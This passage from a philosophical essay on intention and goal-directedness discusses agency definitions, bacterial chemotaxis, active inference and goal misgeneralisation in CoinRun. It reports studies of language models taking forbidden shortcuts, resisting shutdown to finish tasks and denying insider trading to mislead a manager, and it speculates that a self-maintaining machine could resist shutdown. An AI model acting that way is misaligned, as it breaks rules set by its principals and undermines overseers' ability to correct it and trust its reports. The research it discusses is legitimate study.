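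The result also depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and would please his parents. He assigns a utility of 5 to the money, 3 to impressing his girlfriend, 2 to pleasing his parents and −1 to working. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway. Both answers seem right, but the first explains why he works and the second explains why he chose this job.

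### Guaranteeing an effect only sometimes

Suppose a surgeon performs an operation with a 30% chance of success on a patient who will otherwise die. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends the best result it considers possible for the variables it intends to affect.

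Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this addition causes problems. In their example, a program recommends videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot influence but which we can suppose is the best result for it. The program then counts as intending this result, and not the ordinary viewing that it does bring about.

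Ward and colleagues instead guarantee an outcome only in certain settings, where a setting is one way that everything left to chance might turn out. An agent following policy π intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in a set of settings W, if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y as π would have made it in the settings W)

and neither Y nor W includes more than it needs to. If a cure is worth 10 and the operation costs 1, operating is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Guarantee a cure in just those settings where the operation would have worked, and not operating is worth 3, so the surgeon intends the cure. Guarantee death in the settings where the operation would have failed, and not operating is still worth 0, so the surgeon does not intend the death. Ordinary usage is a little narrower than this. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out, we would probably say that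 a surgeon with a 30% chance of success *hopes* to cure the patient.

Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes only outcomes it believes its decision causes. This gives the right answer in an example by Roderick Chisholm. Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he did not kill him intentionally. Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens at the thought of dropping his companion, is a harder case because he knows what letting go will do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that by the time he let go he had no alternative, and that nobody does intentionally what they can't avoid. The difficulty is then deciding when an agent still has a choice.

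The law sometimes uses a broader notion, indirect intention, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By this standard the factory pilot also intends the deaths. The definition covers only what an agent aims at, which is narrower than what a court might blame it for.

### Testing learning systems and language models

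To apply these formulas, we need to know the agent's values and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, which counts an outcome as intended if the system changes its policy once somebody guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every change and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. In one experiment, a game-playing program kept running to the end of the level after experimenters put a coin right in front of it. By the behavioural test, it had not been running there to get the coin.

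They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user described symptoms of a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests its first answer was meant to get the user medical help. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, and stopped if the user mentioned a banana but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

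In a third case, the test seems to give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case the test is wrong. Alternatively, it may have known from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An experimenter can guarantee something to a language model only by telling it so, and the extra words may change what the model believes or values.

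In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) reduced this problem by putting much of the relevant information in files and software tools. They gave ten models computing tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits to cover a budget shortfall. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped complete the task and in less than 1% if it didn't. When the rules forbade it, they took it in 4 of 210 runs, but in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Both comparisons suggest that the models used the shortcut as a means of finishing the task. However, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in the whole experiment, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behaviour alone does not establish a motive.

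The same question arises when a model resists being switched off, since staying on could be an end or a means. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced such resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish its task. The resistance stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, as we would expect if staying on was only a means to finishing the task.

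An intention to deceive is an intention to cause a false belief, so a similar test applies. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a model played a stock trader who had acted on inside information and then had to say whether it had received any. In some versions its manager already knew, so a denial could not mislead her. When she did not know, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points stronger in one model and 13 points stronger in another. The models therefore seem to have denied it partly to mislead her. But when Shkolnikov phrased the question negatively, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

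The terror pilot weighs a harmful means against the goal it serves. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found something similar in the language model Qwen2.5-32B. They had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then choose between causing a harm and losing a goal. Adding a term for the goal and a term for the harm explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model thus seems to choose roughly as the pilot does when he adds +10 and −2, at least when it has to answer with a single word.

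The definition can also apply to designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats an outcome as intentional if an algorithm is structured the way it is in order to cause that outcome. As with the thermostat and its engineer, the intention may then belong to the person who built the system.

### Effects that always occur together

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop, where it will hit one person, whose body will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first model this with separate variables for the trolley hitting the person and the person dying. In this model, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the person, because the impact stops the trolley, but doesn't intend to kill them. If a single variable covers both the impact and the death, the puller intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think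 the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the person surviving.

The terror pilot could exploit this. He might argue that he needs the people only to lie motionless until the enemy surrenders, and that their never getting up again is a separate effect, worth −2, that contributes nothing to his plan. If we give that effect its own variable and guarantee it alone, staying home is worth −2, so by the formula he does not intend it. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, but the formula does not rule it out. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Experiments don't help, because nobody can produce one effect without the other.

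Some effects cannot be separated even in imagination. A pilot who destroys a country's only factory thereby leaves the country with no factories. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic in which someone can intend one thing without intending everything it implies. The logic ties an intention to the decision problem that the agent is trying to solve. On this account, the pilot can intend the result under one description and not the other, but we would have to know how he thinks about his task to tell which one he intends.

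The definition can miss an agent's final goal. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows and not studying is worth 20. If we guarantee only the job, not studying is worth 10. The grades alone are therefore enough, so the student does not count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. If the grades are worth 10 because of that feeling, the smallest sufficient set is the feeling and the job, and she intends both. But we would add this variable only because we already knew what the answer should be. Ward and colleagues also require the smallest sufficient set, so their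 definition has the same problem.

### Intentions as commitments

Bratman would object to the definition even if it always picked out the right effects, because it only compares options at a single moment. On his view, an intention keeps a decision settled afterwards, which beliefs and desires alone don't do.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles that intentions have on Bratman's view. An agent who intends something has to work out how to do it, rules out conflicting intentions, and keeps track of whether the attempt is succeeding. The terror pilot has to work out when most people will be at home. He can't also plan to drop leaflets warning them to leave, and if he finds the town empty, he has to think again. The factory pilot doesn't have to do any of this to bring about the deaths. Bratman's view therefore also distinguishes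 the pilots, but by how they plan rather than by what they would do if the deaths were guaranteed.

Intentions also matter when expected values are equal. Suppose there are two routes to the factory, and bombing it has an expected value of 7 by either one. The pilot's beliefs and desires don't favour either route, but he has to pick one. Once he has settled on the northern route, he arranges to refuel there.

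One reply is that commitment benefits an agent with limited time to think. Suppose the flight passes ten checkpoints, and reconsidering the whole plan at any of them uses time and attention worth 0.2 to the pilot. Each time, there is a 1% chance that he will find an improvement worth 5, so reconsidering gains him 0.05 on average. Sticking to the plan therefore leaves him better off by 0.15 at each checkpoint, or 1.5 over the whole flight. The drawback, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes, is that a committed agent may fail to notice an ideal course of action.

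In a related reply, Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers commitment because it applies to whole policies, which include the agent's future decisions. These replies explain why an expected value maximiser should want to have intentions. They do not show that an intention is only beliefs and desires, since the pilot still needs something that keeps him to the plan at the seventh checkpoint without working it all out again. An agent with unlimited time could start afresh at every checkpoint. It would still aim to destroy the factory by Ward and colleagues' definition, but it would not need commitments. Expected value and a causal model may therefore be enough to say what an agent aims at, but a limited agent also needs a way to stick to its decisions.

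In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose looking for commitment in behaviour. One of their five measures is how far an agent persists despite distractions that made its action less likely. If the pilot stays on course 80% of the time in general but only 20% under heavy fire, staying on course under fire scores log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits. A pilot whose controls had jammed could get the same score, and Pandžić and colleagues accept that none of their measures is enough by itself.

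The paper on chatbots argues that they may not make commitments at all, because reinforcement learning shapes them to choose whatever is approximately best. This is not a strong argument, since such training could also produce a system that sticks to its plans. In more informative experiments, Shkolnikov told two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE", then asked what they had chosen. Their answers varied between runs, even though everything up to the final question was identical and so could not have contained a different choice each time. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. This suggests that they could keep to a choice that was in the text, but had not made one when told to.

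Models may have short-lived intentions about what to say next. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as its own if the researchers had also planted the corresponding concept in its internal activity before the word appeared.

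## A bacterium swimming towards sugar: value as staying alive

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, finds its way to food although it can't steer. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a random direction. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) gives these averages for water with no gradient. In a sugar gradient, the bacterium tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it, one run in each direction takes it a net 4 micrometres up the gradient, about twice its own length.

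When attractant molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface, an enzyme called CheA becomes less active, which makes tumbling less likely. Its activity returns to the usual level over several seconds, even if the concentration stays high, so the enzyme responds more to changes in concentration than to the concentration itself. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, report that in a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information a second, or one yes-or-no answer every hundred seconds. In shallow gradients, this is at best about a hundredth of what the arriving molecules would allow. The bacterium still climbs the gradient nearly as fast as anything could with so little information. Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, explains that much of the noise cancels out over time.

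### Whether the bacterium expects anything

An observer can describe this behaviour in terms of expected value. If the concentration is rising, another second in the same direction will probably bring more sugar, while a random direction could be better or worse, so running has a higher expected value than tumbling. If the concentration is falling, tumbling is better. The bacterium's behaviour roughly matches this calculation, so the bacterium has a goal to some degree on the behavioural version of the account.

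But the bacterium doesn't compare the two options. CheA's activity depends on how the concentration has just changed, and nothing in the cell seems to represent what would happen after a tumble. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) points out that the bacterium doesn't even have access to its own movement through space. It registers only whether a chemical is becoming more or less concentrated. It therefore fails the mechanistic version. It would probably fail the rewiring test too, because it would still swim up the gradient if somebody made the sugar poisonous.

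The bacterium resembles the thermostat in these respects, but it starves if it fails to find food, whereas the thermostat is undamaged if it fails to warm the room. According to the own-good version, this difference is why the bacterium has a goal and the thermostat doesn't.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this. One, individuality, requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A bacterium does so by making its own membrane, but a desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

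Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity, though it need not supply all the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird controls its flight with small movements of its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff obeys the same physics on the way down as someone who falls off it, but only the diver caused the descent.

The normativity condition is that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail, because its reactions would run down if they didn't keep one another going, and they need food to do so. Some conditions are therefore good for the bacterium and others bad, whatever an observer thinks of them. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes the contrast as norms replacing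 laws and goals replacing equilibria in agents.

| System | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Person with tremors from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full definition adds adaptivity, meaning that an agent changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of the processes that make it up. The bacterium does this by changing how often it tumbles. The thermostat also changes what it does, but its switching doesn't help keep it in existence.

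The bacterium in the table has sensing that depends on its metabolism. Suppose instead that its receptors respond to sweetness, so that it swims just as readily towards a sweetener it can't digest. Its sensing is like a small thermostat inside a living cell. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about mechanisms that help the organism but work independently of the rest of it. The question matters because much animal behaviour consists of reflexes.

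A rival view separates agency from the organism's good. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that a system is goal-directed when something larger than it, such as a food gradient, guides it onto a course from different starting points and returns it there after disturbances. They define agency as control that comes from inside the system. They conclude that a bacterium has *more* agency outside a gradient, where nothing external guides it, even though it wanders aimlessly and eventually starves. This makes sense if agency means independence, but it is less helpful for identifying the bacterium's goals, since on this view the bacterium loses some of its agency whenever it pursues food successfully.

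### Scrambling what the organism senses

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to measure how much an organism's survival depends on what it senses. An investigator first chooses a measure of how well the system is surviving, which they call a viability function. The investigator then breaks the correlation between the system and its surroundings, while leaving everything else unchanged, and measures how much viability falls.

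Suppose that 90% of bacteria survive a day in water with patches of sugar. The investigator then scrambles the sensing of a similar group, so that they tumble as often as before but at times unrelated to the sugar concentration. If 60% of this group survive, information about the concentration is worth 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points of survival.

The results are very different for other systems. If we swap rocks between fields, they last just as long, so a rock's correlations with its field do almost nothing to help it last. The same is true of a hurricane that we move to another stretch of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to another forest, because it can no longer use its memory of where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of information that helps it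 keep existing. Babcock and McShea, by contrast, count a hurricane as slightly agential because its rotation controls its eye.

Scrambling only part of the information shows which part matters. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, an agent starts in the middle of five squares in a row and knows which of them contains food. It can eat food on its own square or a neighbouring one. Knowing the exact square takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is on any of the three middle squares, so it needs to know only whether the food is in the middle, at the left end or at the right end. These cases have probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so knowing which one holds takes 1.37 bits. The investigator can scramble the other 0.95 bits without making the agent any more likely to starve.

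Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the test to a simulated bacterium that runs and tumbles on a grid. It starts with a weight of 1, loses 0.05 at each step, gains 0.2 when it lands on a nutrient and dies at 0. It can therefore last 20 steps without food, and needs to eat about once every four steps to keep its weight steady. The food source also moves occasionally. Brand and colleagues found that how much information the bacterium could use depended heavily on its environment.

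The value of information can also be negative. A mutant that senses food and swims away from it would be more likely to survive if its sensing were scrambled. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, this test can distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, because it rests on the assumption that survival is good.

That assumption comes from the investigator. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, but reply that a viability function applies to any physical system, and that almost any goal that takes time to achieve requires the system to keep existing. They measure viability by low entropy, which roughly means that the system stays within a small range of possible states. They admit that a system could keep its entropy low without keeping its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

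The test also needs the other conditions for agency. An electric kettle with a safety cut-out switches off if it boils dry. If we scrambled the link between temperature and the switch, many more kettles would burn out, so the temperature information is valuable for the kettle's survival. But few people would say that the kettle is trying to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude it because it does not make or repair its own parts.

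### Reward as a return to a set point

Animals with brains can learn which actions keep them alive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a theory of how this works. The body has a set point for each of several variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. The animal's drive is its distance from these set points:

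D = (Σ |set point − present level|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>

The sum runs over the variables, and n and m determine how sharply drive increases with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive. If energy is the only variable, n = 4 and m = 2, then drive is the square of the distance. The reward for two units of sugar then depends on how hungry the animal is.

| Energy below set point | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
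|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points, as long as it discounts the future. In a version with separate time steps, where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

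The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the later deviations. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the deviations along the way drop out of the total. Suppose one animal's drive goes from 9 straight to 0 and stays there, while another's goes from 9 to 36 and then to 0. Both get a total reward of 9 without discounting, although the second came much closer to death. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first gets 9 and the second gets 5.4.

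This theory includes expectation, because the animal learns how much reward each action is likely to bring. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to counteract the drop, which this time they wrongly expected. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. Unlike the bacterium, such an animal could satisfy both the mechanistic version and the own-good version.

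### A goal as a probability distribution

Keramati and Gutkin note that drive can also be read as surprise, which is high when the organism is in a state where we would seldom find it. This links their theory to active inference, which replaces the utility function with a goal distribution over observations. If g is that distribution and x<sub>t</sub> is the observation at step t, Levine translates it into a utility for the whole sequence of observations:

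u = Σ log g(x<sub>t</sub>)

We can also translate values into probabilities. Suppose finding sugar is worth 1.39 more than finding none. Since e<sup>1.39</sup> is about 4, sugar should be about four times as probable as no sugar under g, which gives probabilities of 0.8 for sugar and 0.2 for no sugar.

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

F = −(expected value of u) − (expected information about hidden states)

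The second term, which expected utility lacks, can change the agent's choice. Suppose a forager can visit one of two patches. The fickle patch has a 60% chance of having sugar on each visit. The steady patch either always has sugar or never does, with equal probability, and the forager doesn't know which. The steady patch's type is the only hidden fact in the forager's model of the world.

| Patch | Chance of sugar | Expected utility | Expected information | Expected free energy |
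|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickle | 0.6 | −0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Steady | 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The forager chooses the steady patch. An expected utility maximiser that plans ahead would also do this if it were going to return many times, to learn whether the patch is worth returning to. But the active inference agent makes the same choice even on its last trip, when it can't use the information. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. This suggests that the forager is following a rule of thumb that is usually good but fails here. Alternatively, we could say that it values knowledge for its own sake.

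The extra term also makes the size of the utilities matter. Multiplying every utility by ten changes no choices in expected utility theory, but in active inference it would make the forager prefer the fickle patch, because that patch's better chance of sugar would now outweigh the information.

A well-known objection is that a creature that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing is more predictable. The bacterium's equivalent would be still water with no sugar. The standard reply is that the agent measures surprise against its goal distribution g, not its forecast. If g favours sugar, a lack of sugar is surprising even when the creature confidently predicts it. The information term gives the creature a further reason to leave, because it learns nothing in a dark room.

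This reply succeeds, but g now plays the role that utility played before, and we still have to ask where g comes from. One answer is that it reflects the states in which an organism of this kind can survive, which leads back to self-maintenance. Without some such restriction, active inference fits too many systems. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state that any reinforcement learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences and predictions. They regard this as an advantage, because it lets researchers compare the assumptions behind different models of agency. But this generality also means that, as with the twitching robot, finding a goal distribution that fits a system's behaviour doesn't establish that the system has the goal.

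### Organisms that act against their own survival

Guarding eggs is a clear example of goal-directed behaviour, but a female octopus typically stops eating while she does it, and dies at about the time the eggs hatch. If we scrambled her information about the eggs so that she no longer guarded them, she might live longer. The scrambling test, with her survival as the measure, would then give this information a negative value, as it does for the mutant that swims away from food.

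We could save the test by treating the mother and her eggs as one system, but this changes the question, as redrawing the boundary around the thermostat did. Her behaviour helps the family survive, but we wanted to know what she was aiming at. Even the bacterium raises this problem. A well-fed bacterium grows and splits in two, and it is unclear whether the original still exists afterwards. If it doesn't, finding sugar hastened its end, but nobody would call finding sugar a failure.

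Evolutionary biology has a simple explanation for both cases. Natural selection favoured genes that made octopuses guard their eggs because those genes left more copies. Some philosophers use the same idea to explain what an organism's internal states are about. In a standard example, a frog snaps at small black spots because its ancestors got flies that way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach for their purposes because it depends on a system's history. An exact copy of a frog, formed by chance, would have no evolutionary past, but it would starve just as quickly as the original if it stopped catching flies.

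The evolutionary explanation also fits the own-good version badly, because the spread of an octopus's genes may do nothing for the octopus herself. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise refuse to reduce agency to the "selfishness" of a replicating molecule. Most of what a bacterium does helps it both to survive and to spread its genes, so we can't tell from its behaviour which of them is the goal. When the two conflict, as they do for the octopus, her behaviour favours the spread of her genes over her survival.

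People are harder cases because they can know what they are giving up. Some of these cases can be explained as mistakes. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the brain estimates from taste how much a food will reduce drive, so an especially tasty food can seem to meet a need that it doesn't, and the person overeats. That explanation doesn't fit a hunger striker, who knows that she needs food but values her cause more.

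Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that norms don't come only from biological survival. Habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices can also maintain themselves, and so can set norms. On this view, the hunger striker is maintaining her identity as a member of a movement, even though doing so harms her body. This is plausible, but it makes the account less definite. A smoker's habit also maintains itself, and it is odd to say that a cigarette is good for the smoker because it sustains the habit. If one person contains several self-maintaining systems, we need a way to decide which of them is the agent, and their definition doesn't provide one.

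The own-good version therefore needs one of two definitions of an agent's good. Survival is fairly easy to measure, but it gives the wrong goals for the octopus and the hunger striker. Defining the agent's good as the maintenance of any pattern that makes the agent what it is can account for both cases, but makes it much harder to say in advance what would be bad for the agent.

### Machines with something to lose

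A chess program is in the same condition whether it wins or loses, and its moves don't affect whether it continues to exist. The own-good version therefore implies that winning is not its goal, however well it plays. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, such as a function someone else chose for it to optimise.

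This doesn't exclude all machines. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that other kinds of organisation could meet their conditions. An engineer might therefore build a machine that has to maintain itself. Researchers have already taken a step towards this with artificial agents that learn by homeostatic reinforcement learning, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

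A set point is probably not enough. In Brand and colleagues' simulation, the bacterium "dies" when its weight reaches 0 only because the programmers wrote a rule that stops it from moving at that point. A real robot that looks for its charger is a better candidate, because it will soon run out of power if we scramble its sensors. But whether this counts as a loss of viability depends on the measure. If viability means having a charged battery, the robot's viability depends heavily on what it senses. If it means having intact parts, the robot is more like the rock. It can lie in a corner for a year and work again as soon as somebody plugs it in, whereas feeding a starved bacterium won't revive it.

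A machine would be more like the bacterium if its parts wore out quickly and it had to find materials and rebuild them to keep working. An engineer would still have chosen the design, but the machine's failures would now be bad for the machine as well as for its owner. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted shutdown only to finish its task, but for this machine, staying on would be a final goal on the own-good version, and it could have a reason to resist shutdown even when it had no task to finish.

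## A game program trained to reach a coin: reward, learned value and goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether programs trained on some levels could cope with new ones. The coin was always at the right end, and collecting it was the only way to earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on 100,000 such levels until it reached the coin reliably. Then they moved the coin to random places. The program still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin.

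Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The program kept its skills in the new levels but used them to do something its trainers hadn't rewarded. A program that gets stuck or runs into a monster has instead lost those skills. To distinguish these failures, they used Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing how well a system's behaviour is explained as an agent's or a device's, where a lower score means a better explanation. They tested it on simulated paths through a grid. A path to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as an agent's and 30 as a device's. A path that wandered mostly at random, because the starting point had changed, scored 72 and 69. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent description fits better and the reward is low.

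As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, the definition leaves open what counts as low. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their program got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. Whether that rate is low depends partly on the baseline. A policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies on the route. In one level, the trained program jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the program.

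### Four things called value

At least four things in this experiment could be the "value" that the program acts to increase. One is the designer's purpose, which is to have the program collect coins. Another is the reward function, which gives 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A third is the value estimate from the program's critic, which predicts reward. The training process uses these predictions to adjust the actor, which chooses the moves. A fourth is the outcome that the program keeps bringing about when circumstances change.

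Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there or come back. But the program ran on through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

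| Kind of value | Coin at the end wall, as in training | Coin somewhere else, as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose | Get the coin | Get the coin |
| Reward function | 10 at the end wall | 10 wherever the coin is, and nothing at the end wall |
| Value estimate | Highest near the end wall | Highest near the end wall, with or without a coin |
| Outcome the behaviour tracks | The right end, and so the coin | The right end, or beyond it if the wall lets the character through |

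In training, all four predict the same moves, so it doesn't matter which one we mean when we say that the program acts to increase value, but it does matter in the test. If value means reward, the program often passes up the only reward available, and if it means the critic's estimate, the program leaves the place the critic rates highest as soon as it can. Only the goal of moving right predicts what the program does in every version of the game, and we know about that goal only from watching the program. The behavioural version of the account can accept this goal, but nothing so far shows that the program represents moving right as valuable.

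### Why good results in training leave the goal open

In the training levels, a program that aimed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that aimed for the right end. Maximising expected reward therefore could not determine which of the two aims the program learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that programs tend to learn whatever is simpler to detect or gives more frequent feedback.

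Another of their games shows that this can turn a means into something like an end. The program must collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless. For the designers, keys were an instrumental goal, but the program's behaviour no longer depended on whether a key led to a chest.

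More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program became far more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues improved results without giving any reward in the new levels. Their method found two reward functions that fitted the training levels, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and a person could then choose between them by looking at example images. With this choice and some further training, their program got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a program that pursued the average of the two reward functions without anyone choosing between them.

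Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically how a program can do very well in training and still have the wrong goal. Suppose that the coin is worth 1 and that it lies away from the wall in 2% of training levels. A program that always runs right, and misses all of these coins, loses only 0.02 on average. Real training never finds the exact maximum, and if it accepts any program within 0.05 of the maximum, it can accept this one. But if the coin is away from the wall in 98% of the levels where the program is later used, it will lose 0.98 on average. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of training levels with the coin away from the wall is no larger than the shortfall that training accepts, which is 0.05 here.

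They propose instead minimising the program's worst-case regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible result when an opponent chooses the levels to make that shortfall as large as possible. If the program always ran right, the opponent would never put the coin at the wall, and the program's regret would be 1. A program whose worst-case regret is within 0.05 of the minimum must therefore come within 0.05 of the best result on any mixture of levels, as long as it can see everything relevant about the level it is in. The trainers must also be able to create levels where the coin is away from the wall and reward the coin correctly in them. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods reduced misgeneralisation compared with standard training but did not eliminate it.

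So a system can almost maximise expected value in the situations it has met without having the goal that defines that value. We can still study the goal it does have. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 programs to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some learned to find one object, and others to find one and then another. Brown and Young then put each program in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not rewarded a consistent choice between them.

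The choices were consistent all the same. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that a program chooses object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the program should choose A 73% of the time. For 89.73% of the pairs left out when the scores were fitted, the scores correctly predicted which object the program chose more often. The scores can therefore predict choices that the observer has not seen, which is evidence that the twitching robot could not provide.

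The scores also depended on the order of training. Programs trained to find one object and then another still favoured features of the first object, even if the second lacked them. When the objects shared a feature, the second round strengthened the preference for it and had much less effect on preferences for new features. Shape generally mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, a program trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so we can't tell what a program has learned to pursue from its reward function alone.

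### Whether the program seeks reward

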